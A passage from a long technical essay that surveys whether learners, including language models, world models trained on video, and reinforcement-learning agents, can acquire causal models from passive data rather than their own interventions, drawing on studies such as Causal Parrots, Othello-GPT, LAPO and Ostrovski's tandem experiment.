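Differences between places can help in a similar way. Suppose a second building has the same panel, wired X→Y→Z, but X is on 80% of the time instead of half. When X is on, Y is still on in 90% of pictures, but when Y is on, X is now on in 97% of pictures, up from 90%. If Y influenced X and only Y's own rate had changed, the first percentage would have changed and the second would have stayed the same. If a learner can assume that only one mechanism differs between the buildings, it can therefore infer the direction of influence by checking which percentage stays the same.

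*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* applies a related idea to images. The distribution of the hidden sources varies with an extra recorded variable, such as a class label, and that variation can make the sources identifiable.

Recorded trials, such as the engineers' coin-toss file on braking, need fewer assumptions than any of these.

### What a Bayesian learner would conclude

The pictures of the lamps leave an ideal Bayesian learner, such as the one Bengio's Predictor is meant to approximate, as undecided as the film of the wet road did. After data D, the odds between two lamp wirings A and B are

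P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

Any set of undisturbed pictures has the same probability under all three wirings, so the last ratio is always 1. A learner that starts by giving each wiring a probability of one third will still do so after a billion pictures. By then its estimate of how often the lamps agree will be accurate to several decimal places. But its estimate of the probability that Z is on when Y is held on will be 70%, which is the average of the values under the three wirings (80%, 50% and 80%) and is wrong under each of them.

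Now suppose someone holds Y on for 20 trials, and X is on in 10 of them and Z in 16. The odds in favour of X→Y→Z over its nearest rival rise to about 27,000 to 1.

Because the Predictor prefers short programs, it can sometimes choose between models that fit the records equally well, even before anyone intervenes. It would probably disfavor the rival drug model, because survival in that model depends on all the hidden factors behind each prescription. This preference may well be sensible, but it is an assumption about the world that we can't test with the passive records.

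None of these theorems requires the learner to carry out the interventions. A log of the 20 lamp trials would shift the odds as much for a learner that only read it as for one that ran the trials, provided the log records that someone held Y on.

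## Whether language models learn causal models from text alone

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in documents that people wrote. Text is therefore passive data for the model, but much of it, like the log of the lamp trials, records what somebody did and what followed. Examples include laboratory reports, repair manuals and posts about which change fixed a program. A network trained to predict such text might learn how causes work, or only what people say about them.

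### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models do not learn causal models from text alone. A person can learn that altitude lowers air temperature by measuring both in many places and working out which influences the other, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues suggest that only the first amounts to understanding. A model that learns from statements will also learn false ones, which would explain why it answers some causal questions correctly and others wrongly.

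They describe text as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions that passive data lack can be written down. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 1 in 2 chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 1 in 2 chance of having many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates. If every country ate a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would have many laureates. Someone who knows that a quarter of countries have many laureates, and reads that chocolate has no effect on prizes, can work out the second figure without an experiment.

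Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only because the answer was in the training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They tested only how well models answered and don't prove the conjecture. A proof would require finding the relevant text and showing that repeating it was the best strategy in training, which they consider infeasible or extremely difficult.

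GPT-3 scored 45% and Meta's OPT scored 20% on 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered all of them correctly once the prompt included worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without examples. These scores don't show whether the models were reasoning or reciting, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%, and GPT-4's developers may have trained it on an earlier version of the questions.

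Even if the conjecture is right, a model that repeats well-tested causal facts could be adequate for questions that people have already answered. It would fail on a system that nobody has described, so the useful test is whether a passive learner can answer causal questions about such a system.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph in each episode. The player first runs five experiments, each of which sets one variable to 4 or −4 and shows what happens to the others. The player must then make a named variable as large as possible.

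Lampinen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the moves of an expert program they had written, so the network never acted during training. The expert set each variable in turn and then made the best move. In all the training episodes, variable D had no direct or indirect effect on variable E. In the test episodes, the network had to run its own experiments, and D or another variable acting through D was the strongest influence on E.

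The network earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best ones more closely than those of four simpler strategies. Two of these strategies relied on correlations, and another repeated whichever experiment had given the highest value. The network had learned to infer a causal link from experimental results even though its training data never contained that link.

The method works because the expert's way of experimenting is easy to copy. Once the network has tried every variable, its memory contains the information it needs, and its training data included many examples of using such information. In a harder version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the network experimented correctly on combinations that were never tested in its training data.

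These results depended on several conditions:

- The training data contained an expert's interventions and their results.
- The network could intervene during the test. Observation alone was not enough.
- The causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the network was built for the right number of variables.

Explanations also helped in another environment, where the network saw images of objects and was rewarded for picking the one with a unique colour, shape or texture, whichever mattered in that episode. It learned more readily when it was also trained to predict sentences about why a choice was right. In a separate experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three respects, so the rewards did not indicate which one mattered. The explanations supplied this causal information, and the network later chose by shape if they had mentioned shape and by texture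 if they had mentioned texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example episodes in which two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the first two features, so the test does not show what Chinchilla would do without a carefully chosen prompt.

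This is strong evidence against the claim that a passive learner can only repeat the causal facts it has read. It also supports a limited role for acting, since the network learned how to experiment without any experience of its own but needed experiments to find out how each new system worked. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies.

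### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Researchers can look directly for an internal model in small networks because they know everything in the training data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a team that included Li, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a network called Othello-GPT on written sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The main version, described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), has eight layers and a vocabulary of the 60 squares on which a player can move. Its training data came from random legal play, and nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

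The 2022 team found that they could recover the board state from the network's activations, and that this representation was causally linked to the network's predictions. Because the network uses its representation of the board, it meets the "causal" condition that Li and colleagues later set out. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy when matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

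Othello is an easy case for causal learning because the earlier moves determine what each move does to the board, so no hidden variable can mislead the network. The experiments show that a network trained to predict a record can learn a model of what was recorded, when the record contains enough information to determine it.

### A map of Manhattan learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubt that such tests are strict enough. They point out that a program can nearly always predict a legal move without any information about the state of the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

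Vafa et al. (2024) trained neural networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The routes ran between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and each gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from slight variations on them and some from random walks. Almost all the turns the networks predicted were legal.

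Vafa and colleagues added two tests of whether a network has a correct map. The compression test checks that it accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and the distinction test checks that it accepts different ones when the routes end at different intersections. The networks did far worse on these tests, and their performance broke down when the researchers forced detours. A map reconstructed from their outputs contained impossible streets and flyovers. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

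Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion about it. In one test, they edited its internal position from one intersection to another next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. They attribute its mistakes to interference between the overlapping codes in which it stores thousands of intersections. Late in a long ride, far from the destination, it can confuse one intersection with another. When they strengthened the code for the correct intersection, the share of rides completed despite detours rose from 63% to 72%.

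Their comparison of training data bears most directly on whether a learner has to act. The table compares two networks of the same size.

| Measure | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered from internal activations | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Rides completed despite forced detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Neither network had driven anywhere, so the difference cannot come from the learner's own action. Beckmann and colleagues identify the choice of data as the most important influence. A driver taking an efficient route leaves most turns untried, whereas a random walk tries turns whether or not they make sense, much as the engineers' coin tosses made some cars brake in ways their drivers would not have chosen. Wide coverage of actions let a passive learner build a good map, although it still failed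 on more than a third of the rides with detours.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' orbits well has learned why the planets move as they do. They simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network on the positions of the planets and their sun, recorded at regular intervals in sequences of 1,000 observations. The network accurately predicted orbits even in solar systems it had not seen.

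The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the network a little further on a small new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, and checked how it extended those answers to new cases. A network that has learned the state should treat inputs from the same state alike and usually distinguish inputs from different states. For the planets, the new task was to output the force on a planet at each point in its orbit.

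The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they obtained a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each part of the data. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that predicted positions but shared no common principle. Newton's law is short and had generated every orbit in the data, but the network did not learn it from training on prediction.

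The Othello networks did worse on the same probe. They tended to extend answers based on which moves were legal next rather than on the whole board. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. But they argue that such grouping can coexist with a faithful map and limits the harm when the network confuses two places.

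The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a model that transfers to new questions. It doesn't show that acting would have fixed this, because no comparison network could change a planet's motion.

### Scores on causal reasoning tests

Two benchmarks test causal reasoning in language models. Corr2Cause presents problems like the lamp puzzle in words. Each problem states which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a set of more than 200,000 such problems. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) recounts that none of the 17 models in the first tests did satisfactorily.

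Training language models on causal reasoning problems raised their scores but did not make their reasoning reliable. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that after training, the small model RoBERTa-Large scored 94.7% on a combined measure of precision and recall, but only 55.5% when the problems were paraphrased. GPT-3 fell from 85.5% to 47.0% when the variables were renamed.

Each problem in CLadder, a benchmark released in 2023, describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities, and asks a yes-or-no question about an observation, an intervention or a counterfactual. Recent models do well on it. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 on a sample of 100 questions. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's software. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on these and GPT-4 scored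 71.0%. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning. Many questions about the effect of an intervention can be answered by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. In the filmed road example, someone using that shortcut would recommend hard braking. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as question length and which number was larger. It scored 86.8%.

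When they also removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored well above chance without any of the probabilities. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reliably made GPT-5.2 get one question wrong that it had always answered correctly. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning, every leading model scored close to 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.1% with reasoning, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%.

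Clarke and colleagues suspect that CLadder's published questions entered the models' training data, but they can't check this for commercial models. Some of the evidence could have other explanations. A model can guess a missing causal graph or number from everyday knowledge, as a person would. The CounterBench prompts also asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, and other prompts might give different results. Still, a score above 90% on CLadder is weak evidence of general causal reasoning. CLadder also supplies the causal graph, so even a high score from a language model that hadn't trained on the questions would show that it can use a causal model it is given, not that it learned one from text.

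### Why today's models are not a clean test

The models with the best recent scores learn first from text and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers often let them run programs or search for information as well. When a model changes a line of code, runs it and receives a reward if the program works, it chooses an intervention, carries it out and learns from the result. This is acting in all four senses, although it takes place inside a computer.

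Such training might account for much of the improvement. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on causal problems, and reports that the model also improved on other tests, including CLadder. Clarke and colleagues object that the study did not check whether the model had learned shortcuts. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They found a sounder causal structure in models trained by reinforcement learning than in ordinary language models or models trained to copy the reasoning of others. This finding concerns how models reach answers rather than what they know about the world, but it is another reason not to attribute the success of current systems to text alone.

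### What a clean test would involve

For a clean test, researchers would choose some causal questions, such as how certain fertilisers affect certain crops, and a body of training text they can search. They would then train two copies of a base model (a model trained only to predict text) from scratch. They would train one copy on all the text and the other on the same amount of text, but without any reports of trials on those questions or statements of the answers.

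The questions should include cases like the wet road, where relying on correlation gives the wrong answer. If only the copy that had read the reports answered correctly, its knowledge would have come from other people's interventions. If the copy that hadn't read them also succeeded, it would have worked out the answers from related knowledge. Researchers could then give both copies trial results from an invented system and ask about a link that no example had contained, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Repeating the test after reinforcement learning would show how much acting had added. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, researchers should compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer and check that a simple classifier can't do equally well using only the wording.

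Chinchilla comes closest, since it was a base model and had to deal with a causal feature that had not mattered in its examples. But Lampinen and colleagues did not control its training text. The OLMo models are better in that respect because their developers publish information about the training data. Clarke and colleagues tested two of them on CLadder, and they scored 55.3% and 63.9%, but both had been further trained to follow instructions. Neither team removed reports of interventions from the training text, so neither result shows whether a model worked out a causal fact or repeated one from its training.

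## Inferring actions from video that has no action labels

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 62 hours of robot data because video shows movements but does not record the actions that produced them. If a network could infer those actions from the frames, an action-conditioned model could learn from internet video with little or no interaction data. Researchers call an action inferred this way a latent action, a code that stands for whatever action took place between two successive frames.

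### How a code comes to stand for an action

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced the method that most later systems follow, and called it LAPO. It trains two networks together. The inverse model receives a frame o and the next frame o′, and produces a code z. The forward model receives only o and z, and predicts the next frame, ô′. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

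‖ô′ − o′‖², where z = inverse(o, o′) and ô′ = forward(o, z)

Without a further restriction, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into z, and the forward model could copy it back out. A bottleneck prevents this by limiting how much information z can hold. A common bottleneck is a codebook, a short list of permitted codes. The software replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest code on the list.

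A codebook of eight codes allows three bits per step, because 2³ = 8. An uncompressed colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels takes up about 346,000 bits, so three bits can't describe it. But the forward model already has the previous frame, so the code only has to convey what changed. In a game whose character can walk left, walk right, jump or stand still, the most useful information three bits can convey is which of these the character did.

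This training does not determine which code stands for which action, so the last step uses a small set of recordings with known actions. If the player pressed the jump button almost every time the inverse model produced code 5, a decoder learns to translate code 5 as "jump".

The trained forward model is an action-conditioned world model whose actions are codes. The codes can also serve as labels for training an imitator, which predicts the next code from the current frame and converts it into a real control with the decoder. Most of the early evidence comes from imitators, so it shows how well the codes capture people's behaviour but is only indirect evidence of how well the forward model predicts the results of actions.

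### First results in games and on a robot arm

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 video games, using about 8 million frames of play by an expert program. In most of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the real controls. With fewer than 256 labelled steps to train the decoder, the imitator did as well as a program that had learned from scratch through 4 million steps of trial and error. That program averaged 44% of the expert's score. More labels helped only up to a point, partly because the same code could stand for different controls in different situations. To match the expert, the imitator had to play the games itself and learn from the rewards. After 4 million steps of play, it matched the expert on average and beat it in nine games.

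*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, applied the idea to 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games, with a codebook of eight codes and no labels. Given a starting picture, even a sketch, the model generates the next frame each time a person chooses one of the eight codes. People have to find out what each code does, as with an unfamiliar game controller, but a code's meaning stays the same from one picture to another.

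Bruce and colleagues then used Genie's inverse model to label expert videos of CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in its training data, with action codes. An imitator trained on these codes needed only 200 labelled samples to solve as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. In this simple game with few controls, the codes almost completely replaced action labels.

Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, extended the method to robots. To build their system, LAPA, they take a model that can process images and text and train it to predict the code from a picture and an instruction. Each code consists of four symbols, each from a set of eight, or 12 bits in total. They then replace the layer that outputs codes with a new one and train the model on real robot actions.

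In a simulated block-pushing task, the first stage used 181,000 runs, and LAPA received the real actions for only 1,000 of them. The table compares success rates on familiar tasks and on tasks with new blocks or new combinations.

| First stage of training | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| Actions guessed by an inverse model trained on the labelled runs | 44.0% | 32.8% |
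| Latent actions (LAPA) | 62.0% | 49.6% |
| Real actions for all 181,000 runs | 77.0% | 58.8% |

With about half a percent of the labels, LAPA closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between training with no first stage and training with a fully labelled first stage. It did less well when the first stage used videos of real robots and the labelled runs came from the simulator, with a success rate of 33.6% on familiar tasks, compared with 64.8% for training with real actions.

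Ye and colleagues used 450 labelled runs to train LAPA for three tasks on a real Franka arm. It succeeded in 50.1% of trials, compared with 43.9% for OpenVLA, a model trained on 970,000 labelled runs. However, the two systems started from different base models. In a fairer comparison, with the same base model and the same videos of a different robot, the model trained on latent actions succeeded in 36.8% of trials and the one trained on real actions in 32.6%. Each model had only 54 trials, so both differences could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the real actions tied the model too closely to the movements of the robot in the videos.

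LAPA was worse than OpenVLA at picking things up, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. Each labelled run contains only one or two grasps, so the runs may not have included enough examples of grasping. When the first stage used 220,000 clips of people handling objects, LAPA succeeded in 34.0% of trials, compared with 21.2% without a first stage, though it still needed the 450 labelled runs.

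### World models that mix labelled and unlabelled recordings

*Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) maps recorded and inferred actions to a shared set of codes, so that a single forward model can learn from recordings with and without action labels. On simulated control tasks, the model performed strongly with about a tenth of the labelled samples that ordinary action-conditioned models used.

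*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses varied everyday video of actors with different kinds of bodies. A codebook could not capture the range of actions in these videos, but continuous codes could if training limited how much information they held. The researchers then trained a small controller to translate known actions into codes. A planner using this controller did about as well as one using action-conditioned models. This is better evidence than an imitator's score, because a planner chooses between actions by comparing the model's predictions for them.

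*DreamDojo* (2026) compares ways of training a world model on videos of people before training it further on labelled data from a humanoid robot. Training the model only to predict the rest of each video helped marginally. Adding latent actions, which are inferred from the video, helped much more and came close to the results with real actions recorded by special gloves. In this experiment, watching was useful mainly when the model also inferred what the people were doing. That counts somewhat against LeCun's first stage, although DreamDojo's baseline predicted video and V-JEPA 2 predicts representations.

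The newest systems still use some labels. *OneLA* (2026) trains a world model on 11 video sources, four with recorded actions, and infers codes for the other seven. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) notes that most robot control systems still use a small labelled set to turn codes into physical controls.

Planning several steps ahead is also difficult. According to *ReLAP* (2026), most methods focus on single transitions between frames. ReLAP instead trains the codes on sequences in which the model uses its earlier predictions as input for later ones, much as the rollout loss does for V-JEPA 2-AC.

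### Moving cameras and passers-by

The bottleneck makes the code describe what changed, whether or not the actor caused the change. Ye and colleagues found that some of LAPA's codes for videos of people represented camera movements. In LAPO's scrolling games, the code also had to describe new scenery as it appeared.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which both networks are linear and the next frame is

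o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change caused by the actor and ε is every other change. If neither depends on the current frame, training provably amounts to principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes first, whether or not the actor caused them.

Suppose one number describes the actor's movement, with a variance of 1, and another describes a passer-by's, with a variance of 4. If the code can hold only one number, describing the actor leaves an error of 4 and describing the passer-by leaves an error of 1, so training leads the code to describe the passer-by. If the passer-by's variance were 0.25, the code would describe the actor instead. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-number actions. When other changes in the video were larger than the actor's, the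 code included them whatever its size. Random noise spread evenly over the picture did little harm.

Predictable behaviour causes a different problem. If a driver always brakes at red lights, the forward model can learn that the car slows whenever the light is red, so the code doesn't need to include braking. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the code may keep only the part of the behaviour that the current frame doesn't predict. They recommend recordings of more random behaviour, but internet video mostly shows people acting with a purpose. Their advice fits Beckmann and colleagues' finding that random taxi routes produced a better map than efficient ones.

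In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid. To test the effect of visual distractions, they added moving background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. An imitator that had all the real actions could still reproduce most of the expert's performance, but LAPO did worse than an imitator trained only on the few labelled runs.

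Nikulin and colleagues then redesigned LAPO. Their version predicts representations instead of pixels, compares frames up to ten steps apart, and expands the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 with no codebook. The codes became eight times better by their measure, which tests how well a linear function can recover the real action. But the imitator's performance only doubled, and it did only slightly better than one trained on the labelled runs alone. The larger code described the background as well as the real action, so the imitator had to predict both.

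Nikulin and colleagues got better results by using the labels earlier, while the network was learning the codes, instead of saving them for the decoder. They trained the network so that a linear function could recover the real action from the code. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the imitator reached 44% of the score of one that had every label. Even that figure may be too high, because they chose each method's settings by checking them against the real actions, which unlabelled video does not provide.

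They also trained the codes on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth. This worked no better than imitating the fourth body's labelled runs alone. LAPA did benefit from videos of human hands, so codes can sometimes transfer between bodies. But it isn't safe to assume they will when the background is also moving.

### Ways to separate the actor from the background

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough for the code to capture the actor's changes despite strong interference. They also suggest removing shaky clips from the training data. *LAFP* (2026) lists several methods that others have tried:

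- giving the inverse model the difference between two frames instead of the second frame;
- adding a written instruction, so that the code focuses on changes relevant to the task;
- using optical flow, which measures how each part of the image moves;
- using the robot's own state, or the position of its skeleton.

These methods reduce the need for action labels by using other information about which changes matter. For example, an instruction to lift a cup suggests that the cup matters more than a person walking past. LAFP notes that studies consistently find significant improvement in imitation when about 10% of the data has action labels.

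Lachapelle (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* that a modified version of LAPO can recover suitable representations of the actions under certain conditions. Such conditions may not hold in real video. The formal setting of *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), for example, assumes that the actor's choices don't depend on irrelevant changes in the background. A cook who pauses to watch someone walk past would break that assumption.

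### What the filmed actor knew

Even if an inverse model correctly labelled every stop in the film as gentle or hard, its codes would not show that the drivers had seen whether the road was wet, so a planner would still choose hard braking.

The inverse model can also make matters worse, because its input includes what happened next. Suppose there are only two codes, and a slide changes the picture more than the force of the braking does. The codes would then probably mean "slid" and "did not slide". The forward model would predict every slide correctly, but a planner would always choose "did not slide", even though a driver can't simply choose not to slide.

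The decoder would then have to turn that code into a way of braking. In the film, 830 of the 1,465 stops without a slide involved hard braking, so the decoder would output hard braking, even though it makes a slide more likely. Schmidt and Jiang describe a milder version of this problem, in which LAPO captures the visible effects of an action instead of the action itself. If an effect is delayed, LAPO places the action at the time the effect appears.

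Zhang and colleagues assume that the actor responds only to the recorded frame, with some random variation, so their analysis doesn't cover a driver who sees more than the camera. More labels from ordinary driving would not help. The labelled set would have to include interventions such as the engineers' coin-toss stops, and the forward model would have to learn from them, because a decoder only translates the codes.

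### How much labelled action is still needed

Latent actions can replace most, but not all, action labels. When little moves except the actor, a few hundred labelled steps may be enough to match latent actions to controls, as in CoinRun. When the background also moves, labels must also help separate the actor's effects from everything else. In that setting, a few percent of the usual number of labels produced less than half the performance of full labelling. Fine skills such as grasping also seem to need more labelled examples.

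People can use Genie without any action labels, but they still have to act inside the generated game to learn what each code means, by trying it and watching what happens. To control a real machine, someone would also have to connect the codes to its motors.

Letting a robot move is a convenient way to get action labels, because the robot can record every command it sends. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, gave a robot arm demonstrations with no actions or rewards attached and let it practise. The robot built a world model from its own attempts, without using latent actions. In under 40 minutes it learned to pick up an object and put it in place. The best saved version succeeded 82% of the time and the final one 68%. An imitator that also had the demonstrators' actions reached 12%.

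For a physical robot, video can't replace records of what happens when that robot, or one built like it, receives a particular command. Other people's videos can reduce the number of records needed, and a person or a fixed program can choose the commands, but a robot still has to carry them out.

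## Data a learner collects itself against data it is given

Han and colleagues' robot arm did far better than an imitator, but the two systems differed in more than the source of their data. Reinforcement learning allows a stricter comparison, in which researchers can train two copies of a learner on the same stream of experience, which only one copy's actions generate.

### Two networks and one player

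Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment on 57 Atari video games. An active network plays and learns in the usual way. A passive network with the same design but different random starting weights trains on the same records of play in the same order. Ostrovski and colleagues compare the pair to riders on a tandem bicycle, where only the front rider steers.

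Both networks learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates how many points a player will go on to score after taking action a in situation s. To play, a network takes the action with the highest value. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the network rates highest there. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target includes one of the network's own estimates.

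The active network played 200 million steps. After every million, both networks played test games whose results were not added to the training data. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that was sufficient for the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average. They gave similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew as training went on.

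### Locating the cause

Suppose the active network picks at random among four actions in 1% of steps and takes the action it rates highest in the rest. Each of the other three actions then appears in only one step in 400, so both networks have little evidence about them. If the active network overrates one of these actions, it soon tries it, scores badly and corrects the estimate. If the passive network overrates a different one, the active network still rarely takes it, so the records rarely contain the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

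Ostrovski and colleagues tested this account by changing one part of the experiment at a time.

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the targets calculated for its twin | Stops overrating actions, but the gap shrinks only slightly |
| The active network takes more random actions | Does better relative to its twin |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little change |
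| It trains on a larger store of its twin's past play | Falls behind more slowly, but still far behind in the end |
| It trains more often on the same records | Does worse |
| It copies its twin's values for every action | Gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
| It shares all but the last layer with its twin | Matches its twin |
| 10–20% of its data comes from its own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
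| Half of its data comes from its own play | Gap disappears |

In another version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained player. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance quickly collapsed.

Ostrovski and colleagues then removed bootstrapping from this version by training the copy to predict the total points that had followed each recorded action. Its error on the records fell as expected, but its play still collapsed because its estimates for rarely taken actions were wrong. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, and that some experience the learner collects itself is "for the most part *necessary*" to stabilise it.

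### Coverage, correction and value functions

The gap has three possible explanations, with different implications for world models. The passive network's data may not cover the situations and actions it needs. The network may lack the chance to act on its own mistakes and correct them. Or the difficulty may come from learning a value function, which a pure predictor doesn't do.

Value functions account for some of the overrating. A network that bootstraps feeds its errors back into its targets, whereas a world model's target is the recorded next state, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Bootstrapping can't be the main cause, though, because the copy trained on recorded totals collapsed even though it didn't bootstrap. That copy was close to a pure predictor, but it failed when it had to choose the action with the highest predicted total. A planner uses a world model in much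 the same way.

The effects of coverage and correction are harder to separate, because a network's own play adds coverage and also concentrates on the actions it overrates. A larger store of the twin's play added coverage but only delayed the decline, while an equal share of the network's own play closed the gap, which suggests that correction helps beyond adding coverage. However, copying the twin's values for every action closed the gap in some games without any play by the passive network, so in those games information about untried actions was an adequate substitute for trying them.

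### Why planning exposes a model's errors

Suppose a world model scores 1,000 candidate plans and gets 990 of them right. The best of those 990 is worth 100 points. The other ten plans are worth 50 points each, but the model scores them at 120. Its average error is only 0.7 points per plan, so it would do very well on an ordinary test of prediction. A planner that picks the plan with the highest score will still choose one of these ten and get 50 points instead of the predicted 120.

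A more thorough search makes this worse. If the planner compares ten plans drawn at random, there is about a 10% chance that they include one of the bad ones. The chance is about 65% with 100 plans and 100% with all 1,000. Researchers call this model exploitation. Underrating a plan does less damage, because a planner that underrates the best plan takes the next best.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this problem a mathematical form. They consider a learner that fits a model to a batch of exploration data and then uses it to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. For any rival policy, they prove that

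J(learned) ≤ J(rival) + p + ½ (c_learned + c_rival) × H × ε

J is the expected total cost of following a policy, and p measures how far the planner falls short of the rival according to the model. The model's average error on the exploration data is ε, and H is a constant that converts prediction errors into costs. Each c measures how poorly the data cover a policy. For each combination of situation and action, divide how often the policy produces it by how often it occurs in the data; c is the largest of these ratios. If a helicopter tilts steeply in one of every 1,000 records, and the learned policy keeps it tilted that way for half the flight, c_learned is at least 500.

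No method can avoid c_rival, since a learner can't be expected to match a pilot who flies where nobody has collected data. The trouble comes from c_learned, because nobody knows in advance what the learned policy will do, and planning steers it towards situations whose cost the model underestimates, often those with few records.

### Adding data from the planner's own behaviour

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to alternate between planning and collecting data. In each round, the learner plans with its current model and carries out the resulting policy. Half of the new records come from this policy and half from the exploration source, which might be an expert pilot. The learner then refits the model to all the records so far. With errors averaged over the rounds, the guarantee becomes

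J(learned) ≤ J(rival) + p + c_rival × H × ε

The term c_learned has disappeared because the model now trains on the situations its own plans lead to. This data is on-policy, meaning it is produced by the current behaviour of the system being trained. The guarantee holds for the best policy found in any round. It doesn't ensure that ε will be small, because perhaps no model of the chosen type fits all the records.

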